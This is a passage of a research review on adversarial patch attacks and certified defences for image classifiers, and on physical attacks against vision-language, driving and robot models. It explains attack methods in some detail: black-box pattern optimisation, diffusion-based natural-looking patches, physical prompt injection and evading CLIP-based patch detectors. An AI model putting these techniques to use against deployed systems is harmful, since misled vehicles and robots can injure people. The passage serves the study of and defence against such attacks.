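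The 3.52% amounts to 1,760 photographs. On 55.64% of all the photographs, the network was already wrong without a patch. On the remaining 40.84%, it was right but the proof failed. A successful attack may exist for some of these, but the patch would not necessarily look like a flower. The other 96.48% is therefore not the share of photographs on which TnTs fooled the network.

Doan and colleagues note that the certified figures don't depend on the attack, and they don't report how often TnTs fooled these four networks. They reasonably infer that an attacker can get round such defences with a larger patch, but they did not measure this.

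### Two rounds of masks

PatchCleanser needs no special network. It hides parts of the picture before an ordinary classifier sees it:

1. Place a square mask at a series of positions, close enough together that at least one of them hides any permitted patch completely. Classify each masked copy.
2. If all the copies get the same label, return it.
3. Otherwise, take each copy that disagrees with the majority, add a second mask at every position in turn, and classify the results.
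4. If the second mask never changes a copy's label, return that label. If no copy passes this test, return the majority label.

For example, a picture of a dog might have a TnT in the corner, a flower that makes the classifier answer "pineapple". Most masks leave the flower visible, so those copies get the label "pineapple". The mask over the flower gives "dog", and a mask over the dog's head gives "fox". The program tests these two minority labels by adding a second mask to each copy, trying every position. The "dog" copy no longer shows the flower, so its label stays "dog" under every second mask. In the "fox" copy, one of the second masks hides the flower and changes the label, so the program rejects "fox" and returns "dog".

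The condition for a certificate is that the classifier F gives the correct label under every pair of masks on the unattacked picture:

F(x ⊙ m₀ ⊙ m₁) = y for all masks m₀ and m₁,

where a mask is 0 in the hidden square and 1 elsewhere. The two masks may coincide, so the condition includes single masks. With the usual 36 positions, this means 36 single masks and 630 pairs.

If the condition holds, a patch cannot make PatchCleanser return a wrong label. One of the first masks hides the patch and gives the correct label, so step 2 cannot produce a unanimous wrong answer. A wrong label cannot pass step 4 either, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the correct label. If the majority label is wrong, the copy with the patch hidden is in the minority. That copy passes step 4 because further masks only cover more of a clean picture, so PatchCleanser returns its correct label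 instead of the majority label.

With a vision transformer, PatchCleanser achieved 83.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 62.1% certified accuracy against patches covering 2% of the image. Xiang and colleagues also compared the certificate with actual attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The certificate covered 63.6% of the photographs, while the defended classifier was right on 77.2% under a weak attack and 69.9% under a stronger one. They designed both attacks against the undefended network, so an attack designed for PatchCleanser might lower the last two figures, but not below 63.6%.

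### How much two masks can hide

The masks must be larger than the patch, because the program tries only a few positions. For a picture with sides of n pixels, a patch with sides of p pixels and k mask positions along each side, the distance between positions is

s = (n − p + 1) / k, rounded up,

and the sides of the mask are p + s − 1 pixels long. With n = 224, k = 6 and a 32-pixel patch, s is 193 / 6, which rounds up to 33, so the mask is 32 + 33 − 1 = 64 pixels wide. The same calculation for larger patches gives:

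| Patch | Distance between positions | Width of mask | Hidden by one mask | Hidden by two masks, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels (2%) | 33 pixels | 64 pixels | 8% | 16% |
| 71 pixels (10%) | 26 pixels | 96 pixels | 18% | 37% |
| 100 pixels (20%) | 21 pixels | 120 pixels | 29% | 57% |

For the largest patch, two masks in opposite corners leave only a 104-by-104-pixel square visible in each of the other corners. Two masks side by side can hide a band 120 pixels high across the middle of the picture. The classifier has to classify the picture as a dog in all these cases before the picture can be certified.

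Trying more positions allows smaller masks, but a mask must be at least as large as the patch. Two square masks, each 100 pixels wide, hide up to 40% of the picture, and trying every position would require 15,625 masks and about 122 million pairs.

Any other defence of this kind has a related limit. Suppose a picture of a dog and a picture of a cat differ only inside two squares, A and B, each as large as the permitted patch. Copying A from the cat picture into the dog picture produces the same image as copying B from the dog picture into the cat picture. A defence can give this image only one label, so it cannot be certified for both pictures. This limit arises because the certificate must cover every possible patch content, including a real piece of a cat, even if the attacker only ever uses flowers.

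### Results up to 2026

PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on ImageNet falls steadily as the patch grows:

| Square patch | Share of the picture | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 22 pixels | 1% | 66.4% |
| 32 pixels | 2% | 62.1% |
| 39 pixels | 3% | 59.0% |
| 64 pixels | 8% | 46.1% |
| 112 pixels | 25% | 20.5% |

Xiang and colleagues give no figures for patches covering exactly 10% or 20% of the picture, but a straight line between the last two rows suggests about 42% and 27% respectively. The 10% estimate is roughly twelve times the 3.52% in the TnT paper. Even certificates for a patch covering a quarter of the picture, which also hold for smaller squares, are almost six times as common as the TnT paper's figure. PatchCleanser first appeared in August 2021, about three months before the TnT paper, which did not test it. So almost from the start, 3.52% understated what certified defences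 could do, although most ImageNet photographs still have no certificate at the sizes TnTs need.

Newer methods have mostly pursued other aims than higher certified accuracy. *PatchCURE*, for instance, can apply the two rounds of masks to features inside the network instead of to the picture, which saves time. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, compare several methods, including their own, on ImageNet with 32-pixel patches. The table adds the older results at the same size:

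| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Derandomised smoothing | 44.4% | 14.0% |
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| PatchCleanser | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| Three smoothing methods with vision transformers | 69.3–71.4% | 38.3–41.4% |
| PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% |

Jacob and Xiang (2025), in *PatchDEMUX*, still describe PatchCleanser as the state of the art for pictures with a single label.

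*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher figures: 75.5% for patches covering 2% of the picture and about 66.8% for patches 130 pixels wide. The method uses only one round of masks, arranged so that k of them hide any patch completely. If the masked copies receive different labels, the program returns a label that occurs exactly k times, or the majority label if there is none. The paper proves that the masks cover the patch, but not that this vote gives the correct answer, and an attacker seems able to defeat it. Suppose there are 100 masks, k is 6, and the six masks that hide a TnT give the correct label, "dog". If one more copy also gives "dog" and the other 93 give "pineapple", "dog" occurs seven times, so the program returns "pineapple". This could happen by accident if a seventh mask hid nearly all of the flower. The 75.5% should therefore not count as certified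 accuracy in the sense used here.

Certified accuracy also depends on how well the classifier works on pictures with parts missing. Xiang and colleagues trained a ResNet on pictures with random squares cut out, which raised its certified accuracy on ImageNet from 41.6% to 53.0%. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) pursues the same idea.

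The share of images that can be certified depends even more on the task. Against patches covering 2% of the picture, PatchCleanser certified 96.4% of photographs from ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes and 98.0% of photographs of 102 kinds of flower. A face-recognition system with a short list of people might therefore do much better than an ImageNet classifier against patches the size of TnTs, but none of these papers tests one.

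### Size, shape and number of triggers

A certificate holds only if the trigger fits within the region the defender planned for. Overestimating the trigger's size is fairly harmless. A defender who prepares for 64-pixel patches when the real ones are 32 pixels wide gets a certified accuracy of about 46% instead of 62%, and clean accuracy hardly changes. Underestimating the size removes the guarantee, which is a problem for systems with cameras because an attacker can make a flower appear larger by holding it closer to the lens.

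The flower's shape also matters. A round flower that covers 20% of a 224-pixel picture is about 113 pixels across, so the square around it covers 25% of the picture. PatchCleanser's 20.5% for 112-pixel patches is therefore a better guide to this trigger than the 27% for a square with the same area as the flower. For a round flower covering 10%, the square is 80 pixels wide, and the estimate falls from 42% to about 38%.

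Long, thin objects need masks that aren't square. Xiang and colleagues show that six shapes, from 5 by 224 pixels to 224 by 5, can cover every rectangle with an area of up to 1% of the picture. Protecting against all these rectangles, rather than squares alone, reduced certified accuracy on 500 ImageNet photographs from 68.2% to 49.8%. At TnT sizes, the rectangles include a row of flowers 45 pixels high across the whole width of the picture.

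Defending against several triggers at once is harder still. To certify against two patches, PatchCleanser has to check every combination of four masks. On the same 500 photographs, it certified 45.8% against two patches that each cover 1% of the picture, compared with 63.2% against a single patch covering 2%. According to Zhou and colleagues, neither PatchCURE nor the smoothing method they tested alongside it can certify any picture against two patches 48 pixels wide or wider, although a 48-pixel patch covers less than 5% of the picture. Against two TnTs covering 20% each, PatchCleanser's masks would be 120 pixels wide, and four of them, one in each corner, would hide the entire picture.

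Defences without a proof can look better in this setting. *Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025) reports 46.3% robust accuracy on ImageNet with four patches of 1% each, but only against one attack, LaVAN.

### Small objects

A mask can hide a small object completely, leaving the classifier only the background. Certified accuracy is therefore generally higher for photographs with a large main object. It also varies between classes. Xiang and colleagues certified every photograph of a hamster but only 4% of those of an Appenzeller, a Swiss dog breed that is presumably easy to confuse with similar breeds when partly hidden.

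For TnTs, this makes the certificate stricter than it needs to be. A flower in the corner may leave a small dog fully visible, but the certificate must allow for a patch on top of the dog. A defender could rule out some positions, since PatchCleanser works with any set of permitted regions. That would make sense only if the attacker could not use the excluded positions, but the conch trigger worked in all nine positions Doan and colleagues tried.

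Cropping the picture closely around the object helps if it removes the trigger. If the trigger is attached to the object, as with a sticker on a traffic sign, cropping makes both take up more of the picture.

### Certificates for pictures in use

PatchCleanser's certified accuracy is measured on clean test pictures with known labels, so a user can't tell from it whether the answer for a new picture is safe. A program could check whether the answers for all the masked copies match the answer for the whole picture, but Zhou and colleagues prove that a successful attack on a certified picture always fails this check. For example, the whole picture might get "pineapple" while the copy with the flower masked gets "dog". PatchCleanser would still return "dog", but without a certificate for that answer.

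MRCert can also certify pictures that already contain a patch. It looks for a first mask after which no combination of three further masks changes the label. If it finds one, adding or removing a patch of the permitted size would not change the label, so MRCert would give the original clean picture the same label. In a test on 500 attacked ImageNet photographs, 16-pixel patches caused the undefended network to get some wrong, and MRCert gave a correct, certified answer for 35.1% of these. For 32-pixel patches, the figure was 24.8%. PatchCURE certified none in either case.

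The four masks make this approach unsuitable for large triggers. With PatchCleanser's mask sizes, the four together can hide 73% of the picture when the trigger covers 10% of it, and the whole picture when the trigger covers 20%.

### Raising an alarm instead

A defender who only needs to detect the attack can use one mask at a time. The program raises an alarm if any masked copy gets a different label from the whole picture. If every masked copy of the clean picture gets the correct label, no patch can cause an error without an alarm, because the copy whose mask covers the patch still gets the correct label. For a 20% trigger, the classifier then has to label the picture correctly with 29% of it hidden instead of 57%.

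An early defence of this type, Minority Reports, certified up to 74.3% of ImageNet photographs against patches covering 2% of the image when Xiang and colleagues ran it with PatchCleanser's masks. But alarms on clean pictures count as errors, and when they adjusted Minority Reports to keep clean accuracy at about 84%, its certified accuracy was around 60%, no better than PatchCleanser's.

*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduces HiCert, which can certify a picture even if some masked copies get a wrong label, provided the network's confidence in that label is below a threshold. In return, it raises an alarm whenever a masked copy gets the same label as the whole picture but with low confidence. For 2% patches on ImageNet, the gap between clean and certified accuracy was 0.1 percentage points, compared with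 9.1 for an earlier method.

That result means little without the number of false alarms, because with a threshold of 1, HiCert certifies every picture but also raises an alarm for every one. An attacker can also cause alarms on purpose, which may be enough to shut down a system if nobody is available to check them.

### Computing time

An undefended vision transformer took 17 milliseconds per picture in tests by Xiang and colleagues. PatchCleanser took 672 milliseconds with 36 masks, about 40 times as long. With four masks, it took 79 milliseconds, but certified accuracy against 2% patches fell from 62.2% to 44.3%, because fewer positions require larger masks. Derandomised smoothing took 4.7 seconds, and the better version of PatchGuard took 44 milliseconds.

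These times are for clean pictures, where the second round is usually short. An attacker can slow PatchCleanser down by making the predictions for many masked copies disagree. In the worst case, PatchCleanser then has to classify more than a thousand masked copies. Xiang and colleagues describe a variant that avoids this by comparing the masks in pairs, which gives the same certificates but is less accurate on clean pictures. They also suggest using several processors at once, or defending only some of the frames in a video.

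### Object detectors and pictures with several labels

Certificates also exist for object detectors, but they address a different attack, in which a patch hides objects. *DetectorGuard* (2021) reports the first provable protection against such patches, with tests on street scenes and everyday photographs. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) removed the need to know the patch's shape, size or position in advance. Both certify that the detector will still find certain objects, but neither certifies that it won't report extra ones.

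PatchDEMUX comes closer to the TnT problem because it certifies classifiers that can give a picture several labels. It treats each label as a separate yes-or-no question and applies PatchCleanser to each. For a picture of a dog with an artichoke-like flower, such a classifier could add the label "artichoke" without dropping "dog". A certificate for "dog" would guarantee that this label stays, and one for the absence of "artichoke" would guarantee that the flower could not add it. Both guarantees would hold only if the flower fit inside the permitted region.

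## Vision-language models and robots

Doan and colleagues attacked classifiers that give each picture one label from a fixed list. Many newer systems instead describe a scene in words, recommend driving actions or move a robot arm. Tests from 2025 and 2026 show that something placed in view can still mislead these systems, though making them fail is generally easier than controlling what they do.

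### From pixels to words and movements

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures. Its image encoder, usually a vision transformer, turns a picture into lists of numbers that represent what the picture shows. A projector converts these lists into the same form as a language model's word inputs. The language model combines them with the user's question and produces an answer, one word or part of a word at a time.

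A vision-language-action model controls a robot with much the same parts. In the design that *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) describes, the movement is

a = f_act( f_llm( f_prj( f_v(x) ), c ) ),

where x is the camera picture and c an instruction such as "pick up the cup". The encoder f_v, the projector f_prj and the language model f_llm work as before, and the action head f_act turns the result into a movement a. For one arm, a often consists of seven numbers: three for the change in position, three for the rotation and one for the gripper. The robot moves, the camera takes another picture, and the calculation starts again.

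An attacker can search for a picture that changes the model's output, as with a classifier. But a robot may recover from a single wrong movement, so the attack has to keep working as the arm moves and the camera's view changes.

Developers often reuse a ready-made image encoder, in many cases one from the CLIP family. CLIP is trained to turn a picture and its caption into similar vectors. If many systems use similar encoders, a trigger that exploits a weakness in one encoder may work on all of them.

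### A patterned ball on the workbench

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, turned a ball with a 3 cm radius into a universal trigger for robots. They optimised the pattern on its surface to make a robot fail at its task whenever the ball was in view. They targeted two models, Pi0 and RDT, which control a pair of arms using three cameras.

The search needs only the robot's behaviour, not the model's weights or gradients:

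1. Take the current pattern P, which has 128 by 128 pixels and therefore 49,152 colour values, and draw +1 or −1 at random for each value. Call this list Δ.
2. Run the task in a simulator with the pattern P + c · Δ, and again with P − c · Δ, where c is a small number.
3. Compute the loss L for both runs and estimate the gradient as

g = Δ · (L(P + c · Δ) − L(P − c · Δ)) / (2c).

4. Move the pattern a small step against g and repeat.

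Suppose c is 0.01 and the two losses are 0.50 and 0.46. The fraction is 0.04 / 0.02 = 2. With the paper's step size of 0.001, every colour value moves by 0.002 in the direction that gave the lower loss. A single step is mostly guesswork, but the errors tend to cancel over many steps. The search ran for 500 steps per combination of model and task and took about a week on one graphics processor.

The loss combines task failure (with a weight of 0.45), distance from the arm's normal path (0.30), abrupt changes of direction (0.20) and the pattern's appearance (0.05). Yang and colleagues say the last term is for visual naturalness, but it mainly discourages sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. Making the pattern smoother weakened the attack. The pattern doesn't have to resemble anything real, and the paper doesn't survey how it looks to people. The ball is an ordinary shape with an optimised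 texture, whereas a TnT looks like a real flower.

The simulated tests covered 13 tasks, such as opening a laptop and shaking a bottle. In the easy setting the table was clean, and in the hard setting the lighting and materials varied and irrelevant objects lay around. The researchers then 3D-printed the ball and tried five of the tasks on a real robot. The table gives the average share of attempts that succeeded:

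| Test | Without the ball | With the ball |
|---|---|---|
| RDT, simulation, easy | 59.5% | 27.2% |
| RDT, simulation, hard | 33.2% | 2.0% |
| Pi0, simulation, easy | 76.7% | 36.8% |
| Pi0, simulation, hard | 35.7% | 1.8% |
| RDT, real robot | 43.2% | 17.6% |
| Pi0, real robot | 60.2% | 28.4% |

The simulated figures are averages of the published results for the 13 tasks and differ by up to 2.4 points from the averages printed in the paper. Success in simulation still fell by 14 to 19 points when only one camera showed the ball.

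Yang and colleagues report no test with a plain ball, so it is unclear how much of this is due to the pattern. Any unfamiliar object might confuse these robots. The hard setting alone cut success by about half, although it changed the lighting and materials and added clutter. The paper also reports no test on tasks left out of the search. The attacker only makes the robot fail and does not choose what it does.

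### Natural-looking pictures and chosen movements

Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, came closer to a TnT for robots. Their method, DURA, starts from an ordinary picture and converts it into the latent representation of a pretrained diffusion model. It adds noise up to the halfway level and then removes it in 200 steps. Each step computes

u = denoise(0.8 · z + 0.2 · z₀), then z ← u − s · g,

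where z is the attacked version and z₀ the same stage of a run without an attack. Mixing in z₀ keeps the result close to the original picture. Subtracting g, with step size s, moves the robot's response towards an action chosen by the attacker, such as staying still. An attacker with access to the model can compute g directly. Without access, the attacker tries 2,048 variants per update and records the robot's intended actions, which over 100 updates comes to about 205,000 queries. The search uses many scenes and instructions at once, so the finished patch is not tied to one of them.

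The table shows results for the robot model OpenVLA in simulation:

| Patch | Tasks failed | Steps with the attacker's action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 25.0% |
| Ordinary picture | 39.5% | – |
| DURA, with gradients | 100% | 82.0% |
| DURA, without gradients | 86.0% | 67.3% |

An ordinary picture raised the failure rate by 16 points, though the optimised patches did much more harm. A plain ball might raise it too, so the lack of a test with one matters. The last column is better evidence that the attacker can control the robot, because a robot can fail a task without doing what the attacker wanted. But the action the attacker chose was very simple, and the robot already performed it in a quarter of its steps without a patch.

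DURA patches can also be smaller than TnTs. On one group of tasks, a patch covering 2% of the picture made 77% of attempts fail, and one covering 5% made 99% fail. Strong JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, left the average failure rate on OpenVLA at 90%. The researchers tested only general image treatments such as compression, not defences that search for patches. *Detect and Suppress* (2026) proposes a defence that acts inside the robot model.

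In a physical test, a robot arm was putting a slice of bread into a basket. It stopped when the printed patch came into view, resumed when someone removed the patch, and stopped again when the patch returned. The paper illustrates this sequence but gives no success rate. It also measures naturalness with six automatic scores instead of asking people. The patch is a rectangular picture, which may look more out of place on a workbench than a flower would.

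Other researchers have tried to control more than a single repeated action. In *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026), the attacker chooses which object the robot will mishandle by positioning a reusable patch. The paper tests the attack on five robot models but does not try to make the patch look natural. *Tex3D* (2026) changes the surface of the objects the robot handles. This raised failure rates on four models, and control tests indicated that ordinary colour changes were not the main cause.

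*AttackVLA* (2025) argues that a Trojan is better suited to producing long sequences of chosen movements, because tampering with the training can teach the robot new behaviour. The paper's trigger combines a physical object with a phrase in the instruction. An everyday object can therefore help set off a complicated plan, but only if someone has tampered with the robot's model.

### Transfer between driving models

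An attacker who puts up a poster beside a road doesn't know which model a passing car uses. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested this situation with three driving models in the CARLA simulator. In one scenario, the car approached a pedestrian on a crossing, and a patch on a bus shelter was meant to make the model recommend accelerating. The table gives the attack success rates:

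| Patch made for | Tested on Dolphins | Tested on OmniDrive | Tested on LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |

The patches kept most of their effect on models they were not made for, and they made those models give a particular kind of advice. This is a stronger result than the transfer result for TnTs, where any wrong label counted as a success. Combining the predictions of several models reduced the success rate by only 8 to 15 points. However, the patches started as random noise and were only weakly constrained to be smooth, so the study concerns noisy patches.

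Fernandez and colleagues attribute 77% to 82% of the vulnerability to the image encoder. They also report that patches transfer best between Dolphins and LeapVAD, which they describe as CLIP-based, and that OmniDrive's different encoder gives it some protection. Their table doesn't support this, since the LeapVAD patch worked better on OmniDrive than on Dolphins. The published transfer rate for LeapVAD and OmniDrive is 0.85, but the paper's definition gives 72.1 / 71.7 = 1.01. The encoder's effect is hard to isolate with only three models, which differ in many other ways.

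In *PhysPatch*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence that attacks on CLIP encoders transfer to other models. They optimised patches on three versions of CLIP to make a driving scene resemble a picture of a stop sign, without using the gradients of the models they attacked. They then asked commercial and open models which object was most likely to affect the car's next decision. GPT-4o gave an answer that matched the false stop sign for 40.3% of the pictures, GPT-4.1 for 26.1% and Claude Sonnet 4 for 14.5%. None of the models did so without an attack. This shows that the commercial models share some of CLIP's weaknesses, but doesn't prove that they contain CLIP.

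Each of these patches covered about 1% of the picture, changed no colour value by more than 16 on a scale of 255, and was fitted to a single scene. They were not flowers or visible noise. PAD, the defence that looks for content at odds with its surroundings, reduced the attack's success rate on GPT-4o to 16.8%. A TnT is much larger and has to work in almost any scene, so neither the attack results nor the defence results apply directly to TnTs.

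*Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) uses a universal patch designed for infrared cameras. The patch worked on CLIP and a related encoder, EVA-CLIP, and also disrupted written descriptions of the pictures. However, the attacker does not choose the wrong answer, because the patch pushes the encoder's output away from "person" without steering it toward a particular alternative. In the published examples, people are mistaken for a zebra, a giraffe or a frisbee.

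### Do larger models resist better?

A vision-language model should handle a TnT better than an ImageNet classifier does. It can mention both the flower and the dog instead of choosing one label, and a user can ask it what the object in the corner is. It can also use context, for instance to flag a stop sign in the middle of a motorway as implausible.

*VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) found a large gap between how often an attack disturbs a vision-language model's answer and how often it dictates that answer. The study compared 6,615 pairs of answers from four open models, with and without faint noise added to the whole picture. The noise disturbed 66.4% of the answers, but only 0.756% contained anything related to the attacker's chosen message, and only two contained it nearly word for word. One of the models, BLIP-2, showed no measurable change. The messages included web addresses and requests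 for payment details, which are much harder to produce by accident than a class name, so the gap might be smaller for an attacker who only wants the model to say "pineapple".

Being able to mention several objects helps a model less when it has to act, because a robot arm can move in only one direction at a time and a car either brakes or doesn't. The model may recognise a flower and still move differently because of it. The results for DURA suggest that natural-looking patches can affect movement, although they don't show whether the robot models could have named what was in the patch.

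Language models also don't reliably make it harder to hide a person from a vision system. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) compared five small vision-language models with six object detectors. They optimised a noisy patch against each model and added it digitally to people's bodies. To exclude failures caused by covering the person, they counted only pictures in which the model still located the person behind a plain grey patch. The attack succeeded on 9% to 58% of these pictures against the vision-language models and on 18% to 78% against the detectors. These ranges overlap so much that the choice of model matters more than its type.

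The kind of error can matter as much as the error rate. A detector under attack usually draws no box, which another part of the system can detect. But three of the vision-language models mostly drew a box in the wrong place. Liang and colleagues point out that the software that plans the next movement cannot distinguish such a box from a correct one.

Attackers can also exploit a vision-language model's ability to follow written instructions, an ability that a classifier with a fixed list of labels lacks. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) put written instructions on physical objects and tested ten models on answering questions, planning and navigation. The attack succeeded up to 98% of the time without access to the models. But people can read the instructions too, so this attack is easier to notice than a TnT.

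*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) describes how stripes and other ordinary repeated patterns, without any optimisation, mislead systems that judge distance with two cameras. The researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car, and part of the car then appeared close enough to trigger automatic braking. Fences can have a similar effect. The weakness is in depth measurement, not in language models, but it would also affect a robot that relies on such measurements.

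None of these studies tests a TnT on a vision-language model. The clearest results with natural-looking pictures come from two open robot models, OpenVLA and π0-FAST, while the tests on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 used faint patches fitted to one scene. The models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer at the end of 2026 are newer than any of these and may well be more robust, but better general abilities do not establish robustness against an optimised object.

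### Vision-language models as patch detectors

A vision-language model could also protect another network by checking its pictures for patches. Kazoom, Lapid and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Lag, RAG*, tried this without any extra training:

1. Cut the picture into a grid and compute the CLIP representation of each cell.
2. Compare each cell with a database of known patches and attacked pictures.
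3. Select the cells whose similarity to a stored example is at least 0.77, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.
4. Show the vision-language model the picture together with the most similar examples, and ask whether it contains an adversarial patch.

On 400 ImageNet pictures, half of them attacked, a prompt with instructions alone gave 58% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding stored patches and attacked pictures to the prompt as examples raised accuracy to 98%. The best model, Gemini 2.0, took 2.25 seconds per picture. An open model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, reached about 90% on the largest patches even without examples, so the need for them varies.

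With a prompt to look first for irregular regions, the model reached 91% accuracy. That instruction suits noisy patches, but a TnT need not look irregular. The database includes patches that Kazoom and colleagues call realistic, but they don't report accuracy on these separately or test a kind of natural object missing from the database. They also show that the method can fail when a patch blends into a noisy background.

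Adding TnTs to the database would help the program find similar flowers, but the program would also retrieve those TnTs for harmless flowers. The test used only 200 clean pictures, which is too few to show whether false alarms would be rare enough for everyday use.

An attacker can also target the detector. Step 3 depends on CLIP, whose weights are public, so an attacker could look for a flower that controls the classifier but stays below the similarity threshold. The vision-language model would then have to judge the picture without examples, a task on which Gemini 2.0 did little better than chance. If the flower's similarity exceeded the threshold, the attacker could try to mislead the vision-language model with optimised patches like those that worked on GPT-4o. Kazoom and colleagues report no test against an attacker who knows their method. The more weaknesses the classifier and the detector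 share, the easier it would be to fool both with one object.

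## What a general defence still needs

A general defence would have to stop triggers made from objects its designers never considered, even when the attacker has a copy of the defence. TnTs defeated two adversarially trained networks under a version of these conditions. Certified defences provably meet the requirement, but only for a minority of ImageNet photographs at the sizes TnTs need. No other defence described so far has been tested this way with natural objects. A proper test would also need an agreed measure of how natural an object looks in a scene, and a way to include triggers that are smaller or better hidden than a TnT.

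### Objects left out of training

The following experiment would show whether protection against some objects carries over to others, which Doan and colleagues doubted:

1. Choose many kinds of object, such as flowers, toys, fruit and bags, with an image generator that can draw them all.
2. Train the defence on triggers and harmless pictures from only some of these kinds.
3. Freeze the defence and search for new triggers against the whole defended system. Give the attacker the same number of attempts with familiar and unfamiliar kinds of object.
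4. Put harmless objects from the same generator in the same positions and at the same size, and count the errors and false alarms.
5. Repeat the experiment with other kinds left out.

The same attacks on an undefended network provide a baseline, because some objects may make poor triggers anyway. The share of the protection that carries over to unfamiliar objects is then

(u₀ − u) / (s₀ − s),

where s₀ and s are the attack success rates for familiar objects without and with the defence, and u₀ and u are the rates for unfamiliar ones. Suppose the defence cuts the success of flowers from 94% to 4%, and that of feathers, which it has never seen, from 90% to 54%. Then 36 / 90 = 40% of the protection carries over.

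An average over many kinds of object would overstate the defence's strength, since the attacker chooses the object. Even if a defence withstood 20 kinds picked at random, up to 14% of all kinds could still defeat it, at 95% confidence. To lower that limit to 1%, it would have to withstand about 300 randomly picked kinds. A convincing solution would do about as well on the worst unfamiliar object as on familiar ones, without making more mistakes on harmless objects.

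The NAPGuard results on birds, penguins and a flower come close to this test, and so does *The Unseen Adversaries*, which trained patch detectors on one noisy patch and tried them on nine others. Accuracy fell on the new patches, and the ranking of the detectors changed, so a developer who chose a detector by its score on familiar patches would have picked the wrong one for new patches. The best detector for familiar patches used features from VGG-16, a convolutional network, while a simple linear classifier with features from a vision transformer did best on new ones.

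The result also depended on the training patch. On ImageNet, the transformer-based detector's accuracy on the other nine patches ranged from 73% to 84% depending on which patch it was trained on, which is why the experiment needs step 5. Step 3 is still missing, because the ten patches were fixed in advance and nobody searched for new ones against the finished detectors.

### Naturalness in a scene

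A natural look helps the attacker only if it keeps people from noticing or removing the trigger. The surveys of TnTs tested only isolated pictures, and other attacks often have even less evidence. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 48 papers on physical attacks. Of the 20 that emphasised a natural or stealthy look, 11 included no experiment to support it.

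Li and colleagues then collected naturalness ratings of whole scenes. They used a driving simulator to render 2,688 pictures of cars with five kinds of adversarial pattern, with harmless decorative paint and with no pattern, varying the background, light, distance and camera angle. An eye tracker followed the gaze of 126 people as they rated the pictures on a five-point scale. Unaltered cars averaged 3.93, and the highest-rated attack averaged 2.77.

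Changing the viewing conditions improved naturalness ratings by up to 35% and could reverse a ranking. One pattern, UPC, looked more natural overall than another, AdvCam, but AdvCam looked more natural from some angles and at 10 metres. Researchers who show people a single view may therefore unintentionally favour one attack. The patterns also looked more natural from farther away, but this is hard for a TnT attacker to exploit because the flower has to fill at least a tenth of the picture.

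Surveys take time, so some researchers use automatic scores. For DURA, the attack on robot models, Han and colleagues cropped the area around each patch and measured, among other things, the colour difference between neighbouring pixels on either side of its edge. *SeamCam* (2026) scores how well an object blends into its background. But an object can belong in a scene without blending in. *Rethinking Camouflage Image Generation towards a Training-Free Paradigm* (2026) gives the example of a fish in water, which makes sense there but may still be conspicuous. Similarly, a vase of flowers on a desk has sharp edges and bright colours, but people wouldn't remove it for that reason.

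AI judges cannot yet replace people in rating naturalness. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* uses a GPT-5-based judge for this, but treats its ratings only as a rough check and recommends larger human studies. In *From Clouds to Hallucinations* (2026), 21 of 30 people thought the haze in an altered remote-sensing picture looked artificial, while a panel of AI models split 19 to 18. This was a single picture, so it shows only that people and models can disagree.

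Studies with people also measure different things. In *IAP* (2025), which makes barely visible patches, 28 people tried to pick out the attacked picture in each pair. They succeeded 4.2% of the time, compared with 94.5% for an ordinary patch. A TnT would fail this test because anyone can see the flower. In *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025), 32 people rated traffic signs with simulated damage almost as natural as real signs.

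A more useful survey could briefly show participants whole scenes and ask them to mark anything they would remove or report. Some scenes would contain a trigger, some a harmless object of the same kind in the same place, and some neither. If people marked, for example, 12% of the triggers and 11% of the harmless objects, the trigger would pass for a real object that belongs there. If they marked 60% of both, it would look real but out of place. Votes on isolated patches cannot distinguish these two results. Such a measure would solve the problem if its rankings held across viewpoints and predicted how people behave at a real site.

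### Smaller and better-matched triggers

Doan and colleagues left open whether an attacker could make natural triggers that are smaller than TnTs or match their surroundings. *DynamicPAE* pursues the second idea for attacks that hide people from detectors. A camera records the scene, a generator draws a patch to suit it, and a screen displays the patch. Drawing one takes about 11 milliseconds on a laptop. The generator learns by minimising

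λ · L_attack + (1 − λ) · α · L_change.

L_attack is the detector's confidence that the person is there, and L_change measures how much the patch alters the picture. The training software adjusts α to keep the two losses in balance. With λ = 0, the generator's objective is to reproduce whatever the patch covers, and with λ = 1, its only objective is the attack. The attacker can choose λ after training.

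Without the second loss, the generator drew nearly the same patch for every scene. *DynamicPAE* explains that training varies the patch's position and colours at random, which makes the gradient too noisy for the generator to learn which patch suits which scene. Reproducing the background gives the generator a clearer signal.

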